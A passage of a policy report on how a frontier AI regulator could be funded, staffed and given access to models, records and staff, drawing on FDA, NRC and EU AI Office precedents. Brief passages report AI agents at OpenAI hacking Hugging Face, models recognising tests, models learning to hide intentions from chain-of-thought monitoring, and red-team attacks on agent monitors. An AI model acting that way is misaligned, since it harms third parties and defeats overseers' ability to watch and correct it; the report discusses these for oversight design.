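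The bunching of approvals just before deadlines is enough to cause concern for an AI regulator. A developer that pays for a review before release will want a promised date, and evaluators who find something odd in the last week will have to choose between missing the date and approving a model they don't understand. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a partial remedy in the FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, an optional, one-time extension of the target date. In 2008, Carpenter preferred to hire many more reviewers and rely less on deadlines.

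### How the nuclear regulator recovers its costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines fees for service with a levy. In 1990 Congress told it to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it licenses. Licensees complained that they were paying for work that did not benefit them, such as help for foreign regulators, and Congress lowered the share in steps to 90 percent by 2005. A 2019 law went back to recovering the full budget, minus the cost of certain activities.

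The commission charges companies more than $300 an hour for reviewing applications and carrying out inspections. The rest of its fee income, which is the larger part, comes from annual fees. An operating power reactor pays about $5 million a year. Congress still sets the commission's budget each year, and the fees then repay the Treasury for most of it. So the commission can't spend more just by billing more, and it can still pay its staff when a company pays late.

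This arrangement has lasted more than three decades, but it came under strain when the industry shrank. The number of operating reactors fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in 2022. Much of the commission's work, such as research and writing rules, costs about the same for 92 reactors as for 104, so each closure left more for the others to pay. The 2019 law limited this burden by capping the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. Under hourly billing, a start-up with a novel reactor design could also owe millions of dollars before it had sold any electricity. In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors.

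### A levy on five developers

Suppose Congress wants to raise $100 million a year, the sum in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment, from five frontier developers in proportion to their revenue. The revenues below are invented and total $100 billion, so each company pays 0.1 percent of its revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Normal bill | Bill if B leaves | Bill if A's new owner counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
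| A | $40 billion | $40 million | $57.1 million | $85 million |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | none | $7.5 million |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $21.4 million | $3.75 million |
| D | $10 billion | $10 million | $14.3 million | $2.5 million |
| E | $5 billion | $5 million | $7.1 million | $1.25 million |

If C and D merge, the new company owes $25 million and nobody else's bill changes. A merger with an outsider is harder to handle. Suppose a conglomerate with $300 billion of other revenue buys A. If the levy counts the whole group's revenue, the group's bill rises to $85 million and everyone else's falls by three-quarters, though the regulator's work hasn't changed. If the levy counts only AI revenue, the group has a reason to book AI sales under another heading, and the regulator needs accountants to check.

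If B stops training frontier models, the regulator loses $30 million at a fixed rate of 0.1 percent. If the law fixes the total instead, the other four companies pay 43 percent more, a more severe version of the problem the nuclear industry complains about. Recalculating each company's share over two or three years would make the change less abrupt, with an appropriation to cover the difference in the meantime.

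The AI office's funding is most at risk when a company disputes its bill. If A withholds its $40 million while it challenges the bill in court, the other payments cover about 31 weeks of spending. A reserve of 10 to 14 weeks, the target in the FDA's fee law, would keep the office open for 41 to 45 weeks, but a lawsuit could easily take two years. The obvious answer is to make companies pay first and sue for a refund afterwards.

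The European Commission charges very large online platforms a fee to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission fixed the error. The law also caps each fee at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so unprofitable platforms paid nothing. A similar cap for AI would exempt developers that lose money, however risky their models are.

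Revenue is a poor measure of how much oversight a company needs, and a laboratory with no product would pay nothing under the formula in the table. A minimum charge based on computing power or spending would fix that without making the formula much more complicated.

### Influence and independence

Critics of user fees argue that an agency will come to treat the companies that fund it as customers. The minutes of a March meeting on the finances of the next drug-fee agreement list eight officials and seven industry representatives (FDA, 2026). The FDA consulted consumer groups separately. At the April session, they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about transparency and public health, according to the agency's summary (FDA, 2026). The industry seems to have won a concession. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy*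 (2026) reported that a proposed $10 million penalty for running first-in-human trials abroad had become a $2 million discount for running them in the United States.

That concession was about where companies do their research and did not directly affect drug safety. In response to the broader charge, BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, says that fees add to public funding and neither change safety standards nor oblige the FDA to take short cuts. That describes the law correctly, but the industry negotiates the deadlines, and if Carpenter is right, deadlines can affect safety even when the formal standard stays the same. The problem would probably be worse for a frontier AI regulator, because the FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, while in the example above a single developer supplies 40 percent of the budget.

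Fees protect a regulator from politicians less than one might expect. The usual defense of fees is that a regulator funded by annual appropriations depends on politicians, who may be no friendlier to it than the industry is. But Congress has to specify the FDA's fee revenue in each year's appropriations act, and the president controls hiring. In 2025 the administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20 percent of the workforce (ITIF, *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, 2025), even though companies were paying for most of drug review.

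Even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding has not been secure, although it comes from the Federal Reserve and needs no annual vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request new funds, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

The appropriations objection is therefore right about the danger but overstates how much industry money can reduce it. Drug companies' influence through FDA fees comes mostly from the agreement attached to the fees, which the agency has to renegotiate with them every five years. A levy on AI developers wouldn't need such an agreement. Congress could set the formula in permanent law, make no promises to developers about deadlines, and fund investigations and enforcement from general taxation so that no developer pays directly for the case against it. A hostile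 Congress could still abolish the levy, but it would have to pass a law to do so, whereas the FDA's drug fees expire unless Congress renews them.

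## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Technical staff cost little relative to the size of the companies they supervise, but are hard to find. The European Commission expects a contract post at the EU AI Office to cost about €100,000 a year, so the 38 extra posts it wants would cost less than €4 million a year. The office was short of its planned 140 staff 15 months after it opened, and took about 20 months to fill its top scientific post.

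### How many people the work takes

Supervising a frontier developer calls for at least five kinds of specialist:

- Model evaluators design and run tests, and judge whether a low score means that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out.
- Security specialists check whether a thief or an insider could copy a model's weights, and whether a test environment would really contain the model.
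- Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook.
- Lawyers turn technical findings into orders that a court will uphold.
- Investigators interview employees, secure records and work out what happened in an incident.

Few people have two of these skills, so a small office can't simply move staff from one job to another as the work changes.

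The table is for a hypothetical regulator that oversees five developers, each of which releases four major models and files ten documents a year. Staff work 44 weeks a year, which leaves room for holidays, illness and training. The other assumptions in the table are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

| Work | Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 20 releases, six people for six weeks each | 720 | 16.4 |
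| Biology and chemistry | 20 releases, two people for four weeks each | 160 | 3.6 |
| Security inspections | Two per developer, four people for five weeks each | 200 | 4.5 |
| Document review | 50 documents, three weeks each | 150 | 3.4 |
| Investigations | Three a year, four people for 22 weeks each | 264 | 6.0 |
| Incident desk | One person on duty at all hours, in 35-hour weeks | 250 | 5.7 |
| Legal work | Ten people full time | 440 | 10.0 |
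| Building tests and running computers | Ten people full time | 440 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 2,624 | 59.6 |

Adding one manager or support worker for every four specialists brings the total to about 75 people. The office needs more posts than that, because some are always empty. If people stay for three years on average and replacing each one takes six months, a post is vacant one-seventh of the time, and keeping 75 people at work requires about 88 posts. If replacing someone took only two months, about 79 posts would be enough.

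The staffing estimate depends most on how often companies release models. If each developer put out a major release every month, evaluation and biology would need 60 people instead of 20, and the total would rise to about 125. If licensed private assessors did the evaluations and security inspections, as the July FRONTIER text proposes for the largest developers, the office could operate with about 44 people, plus staff to check the assessors.

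Published targets for the EU are higher. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI rules within a year (Voss (2024), *Getting serious about AI rules*), and Transformer reported that he meant the compliance and safety units alone. Part of the difference is that the EU supervises far more than five companies. By mid-September 2025, 27 had signed its code of practice, and 160 staff looks reasonable for supervising that many.

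### The EU AI Office's headcount

The office grew out of an existing Commission unit in June 2024. Euronews (2024) reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of them new recruits. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* said the office hoped to fill the new posts by the end of 2025. In December 2024 Voss counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. An official EU page, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, said the office had more than 100 staff a year after the launch. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

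That would have brought the total to about 160. The latest official figure is 145, which a Commission official gave in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Half of those people do other work, such as promoting AI research and its use in health care. The regulation and compliance unit has 34 staff and the safety unit 38, a total of 72, which is 45 percent of Pour Demain's target and 36 percent of Voss's. Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put it at 36, while the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of parliament that it had over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A *New York Times* report from late September,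 summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still gave about 40, so the unit had not grown noticeably since enforcement began.

That summer the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the office, and the official who spoke to Soares said they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* likewise reported that about 40 contract positions would become available in the two units during 2027. Some coverage nonetheless gave the impression that the new staff had already arrived. McNeil (2026), for example, wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies.

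The 38 posts may also add fewer than 38 people to the supervision of frontier models. The Commission first requested them in November 2025 for proposed new duties: supervising applications whose developer also made the underlying model, and supervising AI built into very large online platforms. It estimated that this work would take 53 people, 15 of whom it would move from other tasks. It considered the existing staff sufficient for the office's existing duties. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups disagreed, warning in a May 2026 letter that the office's resources were not keeping up with the scale and complexity of its work.

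### Pay, delays and vacant posts

The office's job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are good by academic standards, but technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more to an exceptional candidate.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, says that hiring takes several months and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that Europeans with the right skills often move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer London or Paris to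 Brussels.

The EU's Staff Regulations let the appointing authority make exceptions to the citizenship rule, so the Commission could hire a few foreign specialists without new legislation. It could also shorten its own hiring procedures. Pay is harder to change because the scales apply to all EU institutions.

The longest-running vacancy was for the lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of general-purpose models. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and was still recruiting the following May, less than three months before the rules for those models were due to apply (Euronews, 2025). In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to look outside its own ranks, because the adviser would influence later hiring and the office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified leader. The Commission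 eventually hired from outside. Just before its enforcement powers began, it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The safety unit also had no head as late as autumn 2025, so the specialists who joined in the office's early period worked without the two people who should have directed them.

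### Why Britain's institute grew faster

UK AISI started in 2023 and had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Voss put its headcount at over 150 in December 2024, which implies it added about 12 people a month between then and August 2025. The EU AI Office added four or five a month over roughly the same period, then about two a month until July 2026.

The British government deliberately spared the institute much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up inside government. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and it can pay more than the ordinary civil service. A 2026 advertisement for its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, listed a salary range of 65,000 to 145,000 a year, presumably in pounds (AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*). The top of that range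 is about $196,000 at the 2025 exchange rate, some 60 percent above the top of the EU range, though the EU's low taxes on staff pay narrow the gap. The institute is in London, where many AI specialists already live. It has also recruited well-known researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, who make it easier to attract others.

The institute's lack of regulatory powers probably also made hiring easier. As a research body, it can hire people to work on problems that interest them, and it needs few lawyers or case handlers. If Parliament gave it powers over companies, it would need more of both. It would also need stricter rules on conflicts of interest, which might rule out some of the people it now recruits from AI laboratories.

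Total headcounts also exaggerate the difference between the two bodies. Voss compared the institute's 150 staff with the 30 people working on the AI Act in Brussels and concluded that Britain had five times the capacity. But the institute has about 90 technical staff, while the safety unit in Brussels has 38 people, most of them technical. The gap is still large, and at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025. The EU could fairly easily copy Britain's faster hiring and openness to foreigners, but it can't reproduce London's labour market in Brussels.

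### Special pay scales

In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and the July FRONTIER text contains no exception to it. Congress has made exceptions for other regulators. After the savings and loan crisis, a 1989 law let the federal bank regulators set their own pay but required them to keep it comparable across agencies. The law did not cover the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Government Accountability Office later found that about a third of the commission's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave the commission similar freedom in 2002. Turnover then fell, although the end of the dot-com boom had also made private jobs scarcer.

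Better pay did not ensure that the Securities and Exchange Commission had the right expertise. Despite repeated complaints, it failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's investment fraud before the scheme collapsed in December 2008, and its inspector general partly blamed inexperienced staff. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by using higher pay to retain generalists instead of hiring people who have trained and attacked large models.

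Since 2016 the FDA has been able to appoint scientific and technical staff outside the normal competitive process and pay them up to the president's salary, $400,000. This power first covered work on medical products, and Congress extended it to other parts of the agency, including food, in 2022. It is a better model for an AI regulator than a general pay rise, because it addresses slow recruitment as well as low salaries. But it does not protect jobs, as the FDA's staff cuts in 2025 showed.

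No government will match a seven-figure offer. A salary of $300,000 or $400,000 would mainly matter to people who want to do public work but can't accept the pay cut to an ordinary government salary. An AI office needs only a few dozen of these people, so that salary may be enough.

### Borrowed staff and expert panels

Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, can fill gaps more quickly than permanent hiring. The Commission planned to fill five of the 53 places for its new duties with experts on loan, mostly from national governments. A 1970 law lets American agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and federally funded research centres for two years, extendable to four. It does not cover staff of ordinary companies, so an agency could not use it to borrow engineers directly from a frontier developer. People on loan also leave just as they have learned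 the job, and an investigation that ends in court can easily last longer than their stay.

Members of expert panels have rarer knowledge but can give an agency much less of their time. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. According to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), the panel advises the AI Office and helps national authorities on request. Christoph explains that the office can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model. A formal alert from the panel is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

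If the sixty experts on the panel each gave ten days a year, they would supply 600 days of work. That is about as much as three full-time employees, a small addition to a safety unit of 38. The panel is most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a model's advice on growing a particular virus is new. The permanent staff still have to recognize when such a question needs asking.

### Whether AI can replace expert reviewers

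In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI argued that AI will make complying with regulations much cheaper, because models will be able to do many compliance tasks on their own. Legislators could then pass a rule early and have it take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This would ease the choice between regulating too soon, at high cost to companies, and regulating too late.

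The argument is mainly about companies' costs, but a regulator could use the same tools. A model could check a safety framework against the list of topics the law requires, mark every change from the previous version and search thousands of pages for contradictory statements. But in the estimate above, document review occupies only 3.4 of about 60 specialists, so automating all of it would reduce the specialist staff needed by less than 6 percent. Automating the running and scoring of evaluations would save more. The tools could also increase the regulator's workload, because a company that can generate a 500-page report at almost no cost has little reason to keep it short.

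AI models have done poorly at judging the quality of safety proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

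With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The human figure also shows that some pairs are difficult for anyone. The results are still evidence against letting a model decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which is the judgement IVOs would make under the FRONTIER bill. A regulator can't assume that the next generation of models will be better at this, because the newer models did no better than the older ones. The results do not refute the case for automated compliance, because checking whether a company has followed its own plan is a different task from choosing between two proposals.

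A regulator that relied on these tools would be using products made by the companies it supervises. It could not send one developer's confidential records to a rival's servers, so it would need to run models on its own computers. It would also have to measure how many violations the models miss, for example by planting known violations in sample files and having people reread some of the files the models cleared. That work needs experienced reviewers, the staff the office finds hardest to hire.

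## Getting access to models, records and people

Even capable engineers can examine only what a developer shows them or the law entitles them to see. In 2024 that was usually very little. Stephen Casper and colleagues complained that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that outside evaluators could send a model questions and read the answers, but could seldom study its weights, its training or the company's own test results. This is now partly out of date, since in 2026 outsiders have read models' private reasoning, interviewed staff and worked inside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their access depended on the companies' consent, and the companies kept some control over what the outsiders could publish.

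### The ladder of access

Evaluators can ask for eight kinds of access, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Companies don't always grant them in this order. For example, a company that guards its weights closely may be willing to arrange interviews.

The public interface gives testers the same model customers get, with its filters in place. Anyone can test the model this way without permission, so the developer risks little beyond a rival training its own model on the answers. But when the model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer.

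Testers can use a version of the model without safeguards to find out what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting round its refusals. Developers sometimes also give testers the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which can show that the model has noticed it is being tested. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI models with some safeguards switched off, and that the institute had sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The danger of this access is that anyone who steals the evaluator's credentials can use the unprotected model too.

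Fine-tuning lets evaluators train the model a little further. If a few dozen correct examples turn poor scores on hacking tasks into good ones, the model probably already had the ability and the first test missed it. Fine-tuning also shows how easily a user could train the safeguards away. In the process, evaluators may produce a more dangerous model than the one they received. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning itself on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the methods, according to METR's *Updates*.

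Evaluators who have the weights, or a tool that runs calculations on them, can study the model's internal workings. They can search mathematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and look for internal patterns that appear when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model sometimes behaved worse. A tester with only an ordinary interface could not have run that experiment. But anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

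Training records show what the developer rewarded. If the developer penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, for example, the model may have learned to hide them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted the company's policy of not training against the chain of thought as reassuring, but an outsider needs the training records to confirm the company followed it. Computing records can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Both kinds of record could help a competitor copy expensive methods.

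Internal documents sometimes differ from what a company publishes. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that probably high, but called a figure above two plausible. Companies that open such files risk embarrassment and may create evidence for a lawsuit.

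Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Developers worry that staff will give away unrelated secrets in interviews, and staff may worry about their jobs.

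Evaluators working on site can check whether people follow the written procedures. METR's list includes two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies. On-site access is also the hardest kind to limit, because a visitor with a staff login can come across secrets unrelated to the inspection.

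### What the law lets outsiders demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on models. If these documents are insufficient, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Christoph explains that the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

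"Technical means" is broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, and perhaps the model's internals. But neither article expressly lets officials enter a developer's premises or question its staff. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission both powers when it inspects a very large online platform, and legislators could copy that clause.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give their auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the developer may impose its own security and confidentiality protocols. The audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so the developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need to fine-tune the model or see its weights. It could also use the protocols to slow the audit.

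The July text of the FRONTIER bill is stronger on timing because it would give IVOs access at any time. An IVO could examine a model halfway through training or return the day after an incident.

Executive Order 14409 creates no right of access. Participating developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days should be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

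### What evaluators received in practice

METR describes its terms in more detail than most evaluators, so much of the evidence comes from one organisation.

| Published or carried out in 2026 | Subject | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | No company veto, but each could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
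| June | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | The final model, a version without safeguards and raw reasoning, all through an interface | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| August | The Hugging Face hack | Three investigators on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days | OpenAI could redact information |
| August to October | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
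| October | Anthropic's report on misalignment | The company's internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, though unevenly. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were much the same. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

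The four-company pilot removed the veto, but according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could still leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and nobody outside would know. The report also says that METR contested few redactions, partly to protect its relations with the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to hold back in these ways.

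Companies sometimes allow unwelcome findings to be published. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a document that describes a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research examined an early version of the model and advised against releasing it, even inside the company. After seeing the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

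The shortest visit followed the most serious incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), though the two groups still produced a 91-page report. According to the opening statement, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the visit lasted six days and the work focused mostly on that week. The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour after the hack. In late July, METR outlined the questions those investigations should answer and the access they might require. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after such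 incidents, because as far as they know everyone who examined this one needed OpenAI's consent.

METR's longest assessment had a different weakness. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and they reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

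Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions when the evidence has to stay secret. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face hack, doubts that this is enough, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young for standards built on opaque judgement. Her objection is strongest for questions like the speed of AI research, where METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to read the evidence. A regulator could reduce the problem by reading the redacted material and ruling on each redaction. The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary do this when an official objects to a redaction in an IVO's report.

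Evaluators can avoid these negotiations only when they don't need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Three went ahead without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Both developers publish weights that anyone can download, fine-tune and study, but evaluators who download them don't get training records or a chance to question the engineers.

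### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't cover models it keeps for itself. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI would therefore never have had to publish a transparency report due on release, and the 30-day window in the executive order would never have opened. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a provider could also contest a request from the AI Office about such a prototype.

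A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. During that time the model can write the company's code and run its experiments, with fewer safeguards than customers would get. Any theft or loss of control in that period would happen before the release test. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was inadequate for managing these risks, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* recommends that policymakers govern internal deployment.

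California, New York and Illinois cover internal use in a limited way. Large developers there must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, normally every quarter. But the rule seems to depend on what the company chooses to assess, and a summary doesn't let anyone test the model. The better trigger is an event inside the company, such as the end of a large training run or the first time staff give a model access to internal systems. Regulators would then need computing records or well-placed staff to know it had happened.

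### Keeping shared secrets safe

Developers have a serious reason to refuse deep access, because every outsider with a copy of their secrets is another target for thieves. Hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016, and traders used the stolen company results to make more than $4 million. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would house the regulator under the FRONTIER bill.

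Attackers have also targeted AI evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March thieves stole a key to public models from a server one researcher had set up, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing. In May a second group probed its systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to get access to frontier models. At the time, METR had accidentally left some outputs from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could reach through a bug. It found no sign that the attackers had discovered them, but it shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated.

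On-site inspection avoids much of this danger because the weights stay on the developer's computers and the inspectors bring their tests to the site. But the developer can watch what the inspectors look for and prepare for the next visit, so the inspectors should run some tests on a machine whose logs the developer can't read.

A restricted reading room does a similar job for documents. In American software disputes, courts often have the owner put its source code on an offline computer in a locked room, where the other side's experts can read it but print only a few pages. An AI auditor could read training records in the same way. Reading this way is slow, and nobody can run a large analysis on paper notes, so the room would need approved software.

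Dividing access among the members of an audit team limits how many people know each secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR already restricts access among its own staff. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the people evaluating a model see its answers (METR, 2026). Staff should avoid even confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination. These restrictions also mean that fewer colleagues can check the conclusions.

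Brundage and colleagues also propose having AI summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. This keeps the information confidential, but the auditor has to trust the summary, which is hard to do if the developer supplied the model that wrote it.

A public regulator can't rely entirely on visits and reading rooms, because a court may want to see the evidence behind an order. But the regulator has little need for a copy of the weights. It could store only the extracts that a case depends on and leave the rest under seal at the company, which would have a legal duty to preserve it.

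### Evaluators who stay

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in September 2026 that evaluators should work inside AI developers permanently. A few people from an outside organisation would read the company's internal messages and logs and ask to speak to executives. They would also have direct contact with the government. He wants them to watch the company as a whole, because some of the riskiest decisions are about how to set up a training run and are made long before there is a product to test.

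Leicht prefers private evaluators to officials, partly because the government has too few experts. Its departments are also fighting over who will control AI policy, so skills developed in one could go to waste if another wins. Evaluators already know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking if an official joined the conversation. He also thinks putting government employees inside private companies is too intrusive. He doubts Congress will act in time, so he would start with a request from the White House, which companies would find hard to refuse.

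That last step is the least convincing, because an arrangement that begins with a telephone call can end the same way. A statute would take longer but would protect the evaluators whether their findings annoyed the White House or the developer.

The other objection is that evaluators who share an office with developers for years come to see things as the developers do. Leicht accepts this, but he thinks the danger is greater now, while developers choose whether to invite evaluators. He suggests rotating staff and building up more organisations able to do the work. He also concedes that the government would need some of its own experts to oversee the evaluators.

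Anthropic's current arrangement with METR partly tests the idea. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes six evaluators with company equipment and workspace. But they are there at Anthropic's invitation, and the company can still require redactions.

American nuclear plants have had inspectors permanently based on site since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was just introducing them when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. That plant had none, and the first team from the commission's regional office arrived about six hours after the accident began. The commission then extended the program to every operating plant, usually with at least two inspectors at each.

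The inspectors work for the commission, which limits how long they can stay at one plant. For many years the limit was seven years. The commission's regulations require the company to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. METR's team at Anthropic has desks and much of the same access, but no legal right to stay.

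Inspectors with good access to a site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters but did not recognise what they meant. The Government Accountability Office later found that this information had not raised alarms about the plant's safety.

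AI inspectors would face a harder version of that problem, because developers change their methods far faster than nuclear plants do. Much of the work also happens in code and chat channels, so access to those systems would matter more than access to the building. Three resident inspectors at each of five developers would take 15 people, a quarter of the specialists in the staffing estimate for a small regulator. Moving them every two years would limit friendships with company staff and let them compare practices across companies, though they would need some weeks to learn after each move. They would also need specialists at headquarters to call when they found something odd, since three people could not cover biology, security and model training.

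## What an audit can and cannot establish

Auditors who gain access still have to reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The value of that conclusion depends first on the question the law requires them to answer, and Illinois and the FRONTIER bill set different questions.

### Compliance and adequacy

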